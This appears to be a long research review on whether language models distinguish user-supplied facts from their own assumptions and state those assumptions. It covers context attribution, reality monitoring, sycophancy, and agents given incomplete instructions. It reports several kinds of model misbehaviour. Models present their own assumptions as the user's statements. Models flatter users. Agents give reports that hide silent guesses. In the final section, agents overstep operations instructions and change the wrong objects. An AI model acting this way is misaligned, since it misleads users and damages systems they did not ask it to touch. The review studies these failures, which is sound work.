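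Trinh, Zhu and Szyller tested four of these methods in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (July 2026). They fine-tuned three open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on a collection of cybersecurity documents. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions with six passages each, three from that collection and three from documents left out of the fine-tuning. To make sure that a model had learned something, they scored only questions it could answer without any passages after fine-tuning but not before. The methods had to label each passage as already in the model's weights or new to it. The best result was 0.52, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

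The four methods were designed to measure a passage's influence, so Trinh and colleagues had to add rules for turning influence scores into labels. On the two smaller models, no cut-off did much better than chance, so a poorly chosen cut-off doesn't explain the failure. The labels are a more serious problem because they record which collection a passage came from, which is not quite the same as which source the model used when it answered.

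The result doesn't contradict the high scores on AttriWiki, because Trinh and colleagues did not test a probe, and Brink and colleagues built their training examples so that only one source was available at a time. When Brink and colleagues tried questions that a model could answer from either source, their probe assigned 87.1% of the answers to the context. That may be right, but they had no independent record to check it against.

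When two sources overlap, it is hard to tell which one the assistant used because either would have produced the same answer. There may not always be a single true source. The source is much easier to identify when the two conflict. If the attached page gave the rate as 17.5% instead, the assistant's choice of rate would show which source it had followed.

Marking a claim doesn't always require knowing where the model got it. Trinh and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which concerns what influenced an output, from corroborative attribution, which concerns what supports it. To check the 20% figure, the shopkeeper needs only a page that states it, even if the assistant would have written 20% without that page.

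Whether the assistant used the document or its memory matters again when the document changes. An assistant that has been writing the rate from memory will keep writing 20% after the shopkeeper attaches a page with a new rate. A tester can check for this in advance by editing the figure in the document and seeing whether the answer changes to match.

### The model's words or the user's

Ten messages into a conversation with a shopkeeper, an assistant may need to recall whether the shopkeeper said the takings include VAT or the assistant assumed it. **Reality monitoring** is psychologists' term for a person's ability to tell what they perceived from what they imagined. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard adapted a test of this ability for six open models from the Gemma and Llama families in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (July 2026).

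In half the trials the model received a pair of words and had to repeat the second. In the other half it received one word and had to make up a partner for it. Afterwards it labeled the second word as either given to it or made up by it, and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

When that question came straight after each pair, all six models identified their own words every time. Accuracy on the supplied words ranged from 48% for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, in one version of the test, to 100% for several of the others. Copying errors caused many of the mistakes. A model would sometimes repeat a different word from the one it had received and then class that word as its own, which was in a sense correct because the model had produced it. Among correctly copied words, the estimated accuracy was at least 91% for every model with a reliable estimate. A model that always answered "mine"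 would also score perfectly on its own words, and the models did tend to favor that answer, so their perfect scores are less impressive than they look.

Ranjan and colleagues then delayed the question until the model had worked through a block of 10 or 20 pairs. Without feedback, average accuracy was 76% on supplied words but 38% on the models' own, so the models attributed most of their own words to the user. This is the dangerous kind of error for marking assumptions, because an assistant that made it about VAT would tell the shopkeeper "as you said, the takings include VAT", presenting its own working assumption as a given fact. People tend to make a similar mistake on this kind of test, remembering words they imagined as words they saw.

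Most of the models could hardly tell the two sources apart after the delay. Only Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored well above chance.

Feedback after each answer had mixed effects. Average accuracy was about 57% for both kinds of word, but it varied widely between models. In the shorter runs, Llama 3.3 became better at naming the source, but its confidence became misleading because it tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model began to give systematically reversed answers. Across all the delayed trials, average confidence within a run differed by only 0.001 points on the six-point scale between right and wrong answers, so "I'm sure you told me that" from one of these models would not be evidence that the user had said it.

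The experiments used single words, which are very different from business conversations, and included no documents or tool outputs. Ranjan and colleagues also left the limit on context length at the software's default, which could have cut off the beginning of the conversation in the longer runs. If so, the models were guessing about words no longer in their context.

### A user's belief or a fact

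Users often state false beliefs, and an assistant that marks sources has to record what the user said without endorsing it. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this called KaBLE, with 13,000 questions in 13 tasks, and tested 15 models. One task has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. Models often failed to answer yes when X was false, and did better when the question was about a third person's belief.

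The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covered 24 models. GPT-4o's accuracy on users' first-person beliefs was 98.2% when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. These models are now old, but the results raised the question of why a capable model would fail at such a simple task.

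In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (August 2026) gave 10 open models the same task but replaced "believe" with 18 different expressions. With "I vaguely remember", average accuracy was 50 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. The gap was 28 points with "believe", while with "I seriously doubt" accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims. The five largest models performed well when the stated confidence was anywhere from "0% confident" to "80% confident", but at "100% confident" their accuracy on false claims dropped by between 18 and 48 points.

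Nguyen and Salim argue that the models confuse two tasks. Asked whether the user believes something, they check whether it is true. When a second model sorted a sample of the written reasoning, it classed 43% as mainly fact-checking. On false claims, those responses were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. To test whether fact-checking was really the cause, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction that either required or forbade it:

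| How the user puts the false claim | No instruction | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| I believe, think, suppose or am certain | 48% | 37% | 81% |
| I vaguely remember | 33% | 25% | 62% |
| I am 80% confident | 57% | 36% | 82% |
| I seriously doubt | 69% | 61% | 81% |

One sentence in the prompt removes much of the failure, which suggests that the models had the ability but were answering the wrong question. Since the right answer is always yes, some of the gain could also come from the models agreeing more. The tests covered only a single exchange and included no closed frontier models.

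A real assistant should not be forbidden from fact-checking, because it has to correct a shopkeeper's outdated VAT rate as well as attribute it to the shopkeeper. Attributing the claim first and correcting it in a separate step would probably avoid most of the confusion, though Nguyen and Salim did not test this. The phrase "I vaguely remember" gave the worst result, which is unfortunate because tentative remarks are the ones whose source and strength an assistant most needs to preserve.

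### How much weight a model gives each source

Even a model that can tell its sources apart may follow the wrong one. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (April 2026), Li, Chu and colleagues gave 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families multiple-choice questions on common sense and arithmetic. Some questions came after a right or wrong claim about the answer, attributed to either the user or a document. Others came after two such claims, one attributed to each.

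Claims attributed to documents carried more weight than claims attributed to users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. Training after the initial text-prediction stage strengthened this preference, and the Llama models went from favoring users on average to favoring documents. The models must have distinguished the two sources, because the attribution was the only difference between the two claims in the simplest version of the test. But the preference almost vanished when GPT-4o wrote claims that fitted the question's context, which suggests that a well-written claim can influence a model's answers whatever its source.

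Most of the models changed their answers easily. When given a wrong claim, a model with the right answer kept it only 31% to 41% of the time on average, depending on the question set and the supposed source. When a model's answer was wrong and the claim was right, it accepted the correction 78% to 90% of the time. Telling one Qwen3 model to rely only on its own knowledge raised its resistance to wrong claims from 45% to 57%. Fine-tuning another version on examples with conflicting sources raised its resistance from 18% to 67%, but lowered its acceptance of valid corrections from 92% to 65%.

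These figures measure a source's influence on a model, not whether the model could have named that source. The models were instructed to output only the letter of the option they chose, so they had no room to explain.

### What carries over to frontier models

Models are good at identifying a claim's source when only one source could have supplied it and they are asked immediately. They are bad at recognising their own words after a delay, and at acknowledging a false belief when the user sounds certain of it. The removal methods fail when the context and the model's memory both support a claim, and nobody has shown that a probe or the model itself does better in those cases.

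None of the tests covers working assumptions directly. The closest case is the word that the model made up in the reality-monitoring experiments because the task required one. LaunderBench, a benchmark for work passed between agents, also includes a test of sorting claims by source.

Most of the evidence comes from open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, partly because probes and cache experiments need access to a model's internals. Larger models may do better on some of these tests. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that chat models predict what comes next with more certainty after their own text than after another model's. The effect was almost absent at 2 billion parameters and strongest at around 70 billion. But they also found that models use a different mechanism when they explicitly report that someone else wrote part of their reply, so a stronger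 internal signal doesn't necessarily lead to better reports. In other studies, the largest model that Ranjan and colleagues tested did about as well as much smaller ones on several measures, and Cetoli found no clear link between model size and detecting a changed word.

Figures for frontier models are scarce. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, distinguished its own earlier output from inserted text with 55% to 68% balanced accuracy (guessing gives 50%). Results depended strongly on the setting.

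Current frontier models are much more capable than the small Gemma models and probably make few of the copying errors that held those models back. They may still mistake a user's belief for a question of fact, since DeepSeek R1 did so badly at this despite its training in reasoning. Overlap between what a model has learned and what its users' documents contain should also become more common as models improve, because better models will have learned more.

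Developers can repeat the behavioural tests without access to a model's internals. They could have an assistant assume in its first reply that the takings include VAT. After 20 messages about other things, they could ask it who said that the takings include VAT.

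## Testing whether a model states its assumptions in an answer

An assistant may be able to tell an assumption from a given fact and still leave the assumption out of its reply. To test for this, a developer can send it a request that lacks a needed detail and check whether the reply mentions the omission. The developer can then add an instruction to state assumptions and see how much that helps.

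### What models volunteer

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Qwen on 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset. Annotators had labelled 575 of the questions as ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films.

When asked whether each question was ambiguous, nine of the ten models recognised 55% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked for an answer instead, most models answered over 95% of the ambiguous questions, and none asked a clarifying question in more than about 5% of cases. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages lowered the rate of clarifying questions for eight models and left it unchanged for the other two, probably because relevant text makes a question look answerable.

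The models were poor at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but it also called 62% of the clear ones ambiguous.

The models tested date from 2023 to 2025. A second model judged whether each reply refused, asked a clarifying question, answered, or only answered. It had no category for an answer that states its assumption, which is the behaviour most relevant here, so a reply beginning "In the 1982 film" counted the same as one that gave only a name. The study therefore shows that these models rarely asked for clarification, but not how often they made an assumption without stating it.

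Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, counted how often models stated their assumptions. They took 142 factual questions and removed the person or thing each was about, so a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open models, told to answer accurately and concisely, asked for the missing information or declined 33.7% of the time. Of the 471 answers they attempted, only 27 (5.7%) named what the model had assumed or noted that something was missing. The researchers counted these by searching for particular strings, so they may have missed some wordings.

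These models asked for clarification far more often than the ones Su and Cardie tested, most likely because "this chief" obviously refers to somebody the user hasn't named. "Who played Annie?" looks complete, as does a shopkeeper's request for October revenue without VAT.

The wording of the guesses gave readers little warning that they might be wrong. Among attempted answers, the error rate rose from 39% on the complete questions to 52% on the incomplete ones. But the share of wrong answers that the models hedged did not differ significantly, at 22% for complete questions and 27% for incomplete ones.

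Sadi and colleagues also found that their two human raters, despite agreeing closely with each other, had both marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. The researchers had to relabel 247 replies. A test that marks replies only as right or wrong will penalise a model for asking for clarification.

### Missing details in long research reports

A deep-research agent searches the web over many steps and writes a long report with citations. If it makes an assumption at the start without stating it, the user may discover this only after reading the whole report.

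*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) first looks at how three junior researchers used such an agent. The team collected 203 questions, each in its first and final wording. In 176 of them, the final wording added information, usually the scope of the question, an exact technical term or a preference about the answer. The team then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three benchmarks and gave the altered questions to three agents, without telling the agents that anything was missing.

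The table shows what the agents did when the questions had lost every kind of detail that applied. Each range covers the three benchmarks.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi-DR | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

Wen and colleagues based these labels on each agent's reasoning as well as its report. An agent that stated its assumption only in its reasoning would still count as having stated it, so the share of final reports that state the assumption may be lower than the figure in the middle column. Wen and colleagues warn that users usually get no signal that information was missing.

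In one case, the full question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients coughing up blood, and its score on the original question's marking scheme fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Citations don't protect against this kind of error. For the two agents whose citations the researchers checked, the share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly when details were missing from the question.

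Runs that stated an assumption lost more quality than runs that showed no awareness in three of four conditions, but this doesn't mean that stating assumptions makes reports worse. Agents probably noticed the gap in the question more often when it was large, as Wen and colleagues suggest, and a large gap does more damage. The scoring also compared each report with a question the agent had never seen, and no user could read the assumption and correct it. When the researchers replaced a fungus's species name with "a fungus", DR Tulu wrote openly about two kinds of system that might be meant. Its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25, but a user could have replied with the name.

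### Drawing assumptions out with a prompt

Telling a model to state its assumptions helps, but even current models leave many out. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on turning requests for figures from a database into SQL, the standard database query language. The prompt told the models to state any consequential assumption the request didn't settle, and to add queries for other supported interpretations.

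One request was for the average rental price per day of a set of films. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. Averaging the two daily prices, $3 and $1, gives $2.00. Dividing the average price by the average rental period of four days gives $1.50. All four models used the first method. Sonnet and Luna mentioned the choice, but only Sonnet included the second calculation.

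Each of the 204 tests had three versions of a request. Two each spelled out a different interpretation, and the third left the choice open. If a model answers both specific versions correctly but gives only one interpretation for the open version, it was evidently able to give the other.

On the open version, the models named the choice in 38% to 70% of tests. In tests where a model had answered both specific versions correctly, Sonnet returned both interpretations 58% of the time, Sol 48%, Haiku 31% and Luna 15%. No model said a settled choice was open in more than one of 204 replies. When a model stated its interpretation, the statement matched its query 99% to 100% of the time.

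Results varied widely by type of choice. Sonnet returned both interpretations in 68% of the tests about what to average over, but in only one of 22 tests about ties, such as whether a top-ten list should include everyone tied for tenth place. The wording of such a request doesn't suggest that ties might matter.

*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) argues that ambiguity depends partly on the model, since a model that can produce only one interpretation has no alternative to disclose. That explains few of the omissions here, because models correctly computed the interpretations they had omitted in 72% to 94% of cases when asked. But a model that can handle tied rows when asked may still not consider ties unprompted, and the experiment can't distinguish a model that didn't consider the choice from one that did but didn't state it.

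A separate step that only looks for alternatives should help in either case. Xu and colleagues' Decide-then-Answer method uses one call to the model to list the possible interpretations and a further call to answer each one. The software then runs all the queries and drops duplicate results. With a single prompt taken from earlier research, Sonnet covered both interpretations in 64 of 111 open requests, and Sol did so in 47. With Decide-then-Answer, those numbers rose to 78 and 62. The method used about two and a half calls per request. It also treated some choice as open in 10% to 14% of the requests whose wording had settled the choice being tested.

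The paper's headline gain on these requests is 63 percentage points, but that is measured against assistants designed to return only one query, which could never supply both interpretations. The gain of 14 or 15 requests out of 111 is a fairer measure of what the extra step adds.

Ordinary benchmarks can't test whether a model states its assumptions, because they accept only one answer. In BIRD, a database benchmark, the reference answer to "Who is the tallest superhero?" is one hero, although two tie. Xu and colleagues checked 79 BIRD questions with two valid interpretations. Of the 236 answers that BIRD marked wrong, 99 were right under the other interpretation.

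A developer could build the three-version test for the shop. The user says in the first version that the takings include VAT, says in the second that they don't, and doesn't specify in the third. If the assistant answers £50,000, £60,000 and then £50,000 with no explanation, it can do both calculations, and its only failure is not saying that it assumed the takings in the third version included VAT.

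### Extracting assumptions from finished code

A developer can also leave the answer alone and ask for a list of assumptions afterwards. Wu's AssumptionMiner does this for code. In its main example, a user asks for a login system that checks credentials and returns a session token, the string that keeps a user logged in. The resulting code is less than a dozen lines long and contains at least five assumptions:

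- It stores passwords using MD5, an old scrambling method that is no longer secure.
- The session token is a plain random identifier that never expires.
- After three failed attempts the program stops with a bare error.
- Sessions exist only in memory, so a restart logs everyone out.
- The program searches its records one by one, which gets slow as they grow.

The code would work and would pass a test that logs in with a correct password. The tool makes the assumptions explicit and lets the user change them in four steps.

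1. A prompt gives a language model the original request and the finished code. It asks for every design decision that the request didn't require, with a realistic alternative to each.
2. The model returns each decision as a structured record, with a category, a description, a reason, the alternatives, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a severity. The record for the passwords gives MD5 as the choice and bcrypt, a more secure method, as an alternative.
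3. A program links each record to the code. It searches for words from the record and then narrows the match to the smallest relevant block, in this case the function that scrambles passwords.
4. If the user replaces MD5 with bcrypt, the software sends the model only that function, a few surrounding lines and the revised assumption. It then pastes the new version into the program.

In the login example this changed about 40% of the text, compared with 85% when the model rewrote everything. Across the 180 tasks in Wu's benchmark, however, only 83% of the programs revised this way compiled, while all of those revised by less selective methods did. The failures occurred mainly because changing one assumption could break code that depended on another. For example, switching to bcrypt can leave behind error handling written for the old method. The links are also unreliable. On a set that people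 had checked, they identified the right lines 57% of the time, slightly less often than a simple keyword search.

The benchmark contains 676 reference assumptions, and Wu scored the extracted lists against them with **F1**, which rewards a list for being both complete and free of extras:

F1 = 2 × matches ÷ (assumptions listed + assumptions in the reference)

The best combination of open models scored 0.816 when assumptions only had to be in the same category to match. There are six categories, including input validation and error policy. For example, if the task is to find two numbers that add up to a target, "returns an empty list if there is no such pair" and "returns only the first pair found" both fall under error policy, so a tool that lists one gets credit for the other.

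The stricter rule also requires the description to name the same decision as the reference, which lowers F1 to 0.66. The combined models listed 689 assumptions. Calculating from the scores gives about 557 matches by category and about 452 by decision, so roughly 100 assumptions were in the right category but named a different decision from the reference.

The category score is even less informative than that suggests. The four most common categories appear in 86%, 81%, 76% and 75% of tasks. A program that never read the code and always listed one assumption from each of those four would make 720 guesses and get about 572 matches. Its F1 would be 1,144 ÷ 1,396, or 0.82, which is as good as the real system's. Only the stricter score shows that the models were reading the code.

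The stricter score also has problems. A program decides whether two descriptions name the same decision by how similar the sentences are, and the program agreed with human judgement on 24 of 30 sample pairs. GPT-4o wrote the reference lists, and people checked only 109 of the 676 entries, though they found almost all of those valid. A score of 0.66 therefore measures agreement with GPT-4o more than completeness. The benchmark also has only five security assumptions, too few to show whether the tool would reliably catch something like MD5.

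### Assumptions about the user

Some assumptions are about what the user wants. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) examined 72 replies by three models to ambiguous social situations and found that only nine left the uncertainty open. A model that settles on one account of a quarrel may also have assumed what the user hopes to hear.

In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) tried to get models to state their assumptions about users. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. They gave models a user's message and asked for the three most likely "mental models" of that user, with a probability for each. When one user asked if it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at supermarkets, GPT-4o assigned 50% to the user being annoyed by special privileges, 30% to wanting justification and 20%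 to disliking rules. Across three sets of messages about personal problems, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' lists.

To test whether such assumptions affect behaviour, the researchers had models score each message on nine scales, such as how much the user wants emotional support. They trained probes to predict the scores from the activations of two Llama models, then pushed the activations up or down along the directions the probes found. Strengthening the assumptions that users wanted support or validation generally made replies more validating, and weakening them did the reverse. Changing the assumptions harmed the general quality of replies much less than pushing directly against sycophancy did.

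Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made replies vaguer, although the researchers had expected it to reduce sycophancy. The method also had little effect on factual sycophancy, such as agreeing with a wrong answer to a trivia question. The directions may capture features of language that only correlate with an assumption, so the experiment doesn't establish that the models hold the assumptions they list.

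Cheng and colleagues suggest that models learned these assumptions from conversations between people. For messages written to fish for reassurance, participants chose comfort or reassurance as the main thing sought in 94% of cases when the message was addressed to people, but in only 58% when they imagined asking an AI. Some of this difference may come from the slightly different wording of the questions, since one group judged what the asker was seeking and the other said what they themselves would expect from an AI.

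Asking for the assumptions before the reply could also make the reply more sycophantic. Stating an assumption didn't remove its effect on the reply, and may have increased it. However, no user saw the list of assumptions in these experiments. A user who read "I've assumed you want reassurance" could reply that they wanted an honest opinion.

### Whether a later list reports or reconstructs

Suppose the assistant replies that October revenue without VAT was £60,000, and the shopkeeper asks what it assumed. It might answer, "I assumed the takings already excluded VAT." But it could well give the same answer if it had forgotten about VAT. The answer would then correctly identify what must be true for £60,000 to be right, but misdescribe how the assistant reached that figure.

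AssumptionMiner's lists are reconstructions in this sense. The extraction prompt takes finished code as its input, and a model that didn't write the code can fill in the records, although Wu describes the model as producing code and assumptions together. This is good enough for most purposes. If the code uses MD5, the developer needs to know, whatever the model's reason for choosing it. The field that gives the reason for each choice deserves less trust, because the extractor can only guess the reason from the code. The extractor also sometimes lists a decision that isn't in the code, such as session tokens that expire after an hour.

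Studies of how models explain their own decisions support this caution. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to explain a decision by editing the input so that the decision would change. Larger models succeeded more often. A prompt that guided the models with rationales made their explanations more like human ones but less faithful to their own decisions. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that when a model is asked to explain an answer it didn't choose, its explanation justifies that answer and is not evidence of an earlier decision. The same applies when a model lists the assumptions in another model's code.

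Cheng and colleagues' probes of the 8-billion-parameter Llama's activations worked better with scores that a larger Llama had given to the same messages than with the small model's own scores. If the small model had special access to its own assumptions, its own scores should have been the easiest to predict. It may just be bad at scoring, but its self-descriptions were clearly not a privileged source of information about its assumptions. The cache experiments by Afendulev and colleagues are more encouraging because they linked a model's report to a trace left over from answering, but nobody has shown the same for working assumptions.

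Writing the assumption before the answer avoids part of the problem. In Decide-then-Answer, each call receives one interpretation as its instruction, so the interpretation can shape the query. The shopkeeper's assistant could likewise write "takings include 20% VAT" first and calculate from that line. If a developer changes the line to "takings exclude VAT" and the answer is still £50,000, the assistant wasn't using the line.

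## Testing agents on incomplete instructions

Suppose the shopkeeper asks an agent to prepare the shop's VAT return. The agent finds October takings of £60,000 and assumes that they include VAT. It works out £50,000 of sales and £10,000 of tax, enters both on the return, schedules a £10,000 payment and updates the cash forecast. It then reports that the return is ready. If the takings excluded VAT, the tax on them should have been £12,000, so the return, the payment and the forecast are all wrong. The shopkeeper sees only the report, and nothing in it suggests a mistake.

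Longer tasks require more assumptions. If an agent makes 20 of them and each is 98% likely to be right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 67%, provided the errors are independent.

Unlike a chat assistant, an agent can look things up. It might open the shop's bookkeeping program and find a setting that shows whether takings include VAT. That would replace the assumption with an established fact without taking any of the shopkeeper's time. A good test therefore has to consider whether the agent could have found the missing detail itself, as well as whether it asked.

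### How early errors spread

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on web, operating-system, database and simulated-robot tasks. They lengthened the tasks in stages, and success rates held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply.

A model used as judge sorted the failures into seven categories. In one example of an accumulating error, an agent builds a table early on that mistakenly includes deleted records. Every later analysis reuses the table, so all the results are too high.

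Another category is false assumptions, where the agent's beliefs persistently fail to match the task or its observations. False assumptions and two kinds of memory failure together made up 27.5% of the failures.

The category differs from working assumptions as defined here. One of its examples is an agent that enters a made-up name in a form after the user told it not to invent personal information. That agent broke an instruction that left no gap to fill. Another agent, asked for "churned users" (customers who have left), chose to define them as users who had not logged in for 30 days. This is a working assumption, but Wang and colleagues class it as an instruction failure. The boundaries between categories are also uncertain, since two experts who labelled the same 40 failures reached a kappa of only 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

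### Removing details from software tasks

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, started with 500 real software issues that human reviewers had judged clear enough to solve. An issue is a bug report or a request for a change, and an agent solves it if the revised code passes the project's tests. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a summary that kept the technical terms but lost much of the detail. The researchers then compared three settings:

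- In the full setting, the agent received the original issue.
- In the hidden setting, it received only the summary.
- In the interactive setting, it received the summary and could question a simulated user who had the original.

The agents almost never asked questions unless prompted to. When the prompt required questions, all six models solved significantly more issues than in the hidden setting, with a gain of up to 74%. They still solved fewer than when they were given the full issue. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-issue performance, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

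The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, so some of the gain may have come from help that a real user couldn't give. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the issues for which it obtained file locations and 38% of the rest.

In a second experiment, each agent received either a full issue or a summary and could choose whether to ask questions. The neutral prompt allowed questions if anything was unclear, and the strong prompt described asking as critical to success.

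| Model | Summaries it didn't ask about, neutral prompt | Same, strong prompt | Full issues it asked about, neutral prompt | Same, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 0% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 94% | 30% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 46% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

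The strong prompt improved Claude Sonnet 4 on both counts. It made Llama ask about nearly everything and DeepSeek ask about almost nothing, while Qwen never asked under any prompt. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond more consistently. A developer would still need to test an instruction on each model before relying on it.

The experiment counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that searched the code for longer before asking would have been counted as not asking, although searching first is often sensible. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that the Claude Sonnet models explored the code and then asked only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per issue, compared with Qwen's six, and obtained nearly as much information.

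In the hidden setting, Qwen sometimes filled gaps correctly from its own knowledge, which may have raised its score. The issues are public, so some of them may be in a model's training data. The model would then be recalling the missing detail, and its success would be weak evidence of how it handles a private project.

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models without tools or a codebase to search. Annotators deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming problems and, for each deleted detail, wrote a question that would recover it. At every turn, the model had to either ask one question or write the code.

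The problems needed about 1.65 questions on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29, or 0.24 when it reasoned at length first. When two details were missing, even the best model asked about both in only 8% of cases. When three were missing, almost no run recovered all of them.

The models did best when the missing detail was obvious. Three of them always asked about missing numerical precision, such as how many decimal places to print. When a comparison rule was missing, such as how to break a tie, no model asked about it in more than 12.5% of cases. Some types of gap probably had only a handful of examples, but Xu and colleagues found the same weakness with ties in database queries.

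### Checking that a missing detail matters

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, ran agents repeatedly to test whether deleting a detail from the instructions made a difference. They took long tasks from three existing benchmarks, covering office work, software repairs and the use of external tools. They kept only tasks on which agents did reasonably well with full instructions, so that later failures were more likely to come from the missing information.

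A language model split each instruction into pieces, such as a file location or a spending limit. It rated how important each piece was and how easily an agent could guess it. The researchers deleted one or two pieces, ran agents several times on what was left, and compared the runs' final states.

| Result of the repeated runs | Class | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Every run fails | Outcome-critical | The agent needs the detail |
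| Some runs succeed, and the end states differ | Divergent | The agent is guessing |
| Every run succeeds | Benign | The agent can infer the detail |
| Every run fails in the same way, and a judge finds that it did what the shortened request asked | New task | The deletion created a different, complete request |

The last class, new tasks, is needed because deleting words doesn't always leave a gap. For example, removing the age range from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a clear request for all users. Of 233 candidates made from the office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. The final benchmark has 285 variants across the three sources, including 70 benign ones on which a good agent has little reason to ask for clarification.

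Claude Opus 4.5 solved all the original tool-use tasks, which the researchers had selected partly because it could solve them. It solved 47% of the incomplete versions, and 78% when it could ask a simulated user questions. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its runs on these tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%.

These success rates are generous because an agent got credit for a task if any one of three runs succeeded. An agent that picked at random between two readings of a request would pick the right one at least once in three runs 87.5% of the time, but a user who ran it once would get the right reading only half the time.

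Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. One version described a supervisor who was waiting to answer questions and told the agent not to guess. Another described a busy executive and told the agent to interrupt only to prevent a factual failure and to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. The agent asked the supervisor 266 questions over 300 runs and the executive 124. Being able to ask raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 points with the supervisor and 16.7 with the executive, so the executive version produced about two-thirds of the benefit with fewer than half as many questions. The agent also asked more often when the missing detail was critical than when it was benign, so it could evidently tell, at least roughly, which questions were worth an interruption.

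### Requirements that nobody wrote down

In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) collected 163 real requests to fix or extend software, averaging about 300 words, and used them without deleting any details. GPT-5.4 compared each request with the discussion around it, the code that developers eventually accepted and the project's tests. It then listed the requirements that a programmer would have had to infer, and two of the researchers checked every list. The average task had 4.5 such requirements.

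One request reported that a program wrongly removed spaces from the ends of values when importing tab-separated files. The request didn't mention that the handling of comma-separated files had to stay the same, so an agent that changed the shared import code could fix the bug but break comma-separated imports.

The researchers tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, three programs that run a model as a coding agent, each with six models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. On average, the agents solved 31.5% of the tasks. The first cause of failure was a missed or misunderstood requirement in 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, depending on the combination of program and model. This was the largest source of failure in most combinations.

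The agents were best at recovering the purpose and scope of a change and weaker on details nearer the code. Claude Code scored lowest on code structure and naming conventions, where its runs covered 54.2% of the unstated requirements. Codex covered 42.0% of the requirements in that category and 41.9% of those about the meaning of data structures. An agent can often find such conventions by reading the surrounding code, so many of these failures called for a closer look at the project rather than a question to the user, which the agents had no way to ask.

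The program used to run the model affected where agents failed. With the same DeepSeek model, Codex solved 40.5% of tasks and Claude Code solved 39.3%, but 26.4% of Codex runs and 40.5% of Claude Code runs were requirement failures.

The figures probably overstate the role of missing requirements somewhat, because the judge assigned each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong, and understanding the request is the first stage. The lists also rely on what the original developers did, so they may include choices that another competent developer would have made differently.

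### Acting beyond the instruction

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on operations work, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. A wrong guess in this work can do immediate damage, whereas a wrong guess in writing code usually produces something that a person can reject. They based 69 tasks on documented incidents, security flaws and known behaviour of tools, and wrote 32 versions of each instruction.

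The correct action was the same in every version, but the versions differed in how clearly they stated it, how exactly they identified its target, and whether a mistake would spread to a shared system. A vague instruction might refer to "the old one" when several objects fit that description. Software compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than it needed to.

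The agents overstepped in one of these ways in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the program and model. The range in the paper's abstract, 55.8% to 67.8%, covers only runs in which the agent acted. The models included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the strongest current agents may do better.

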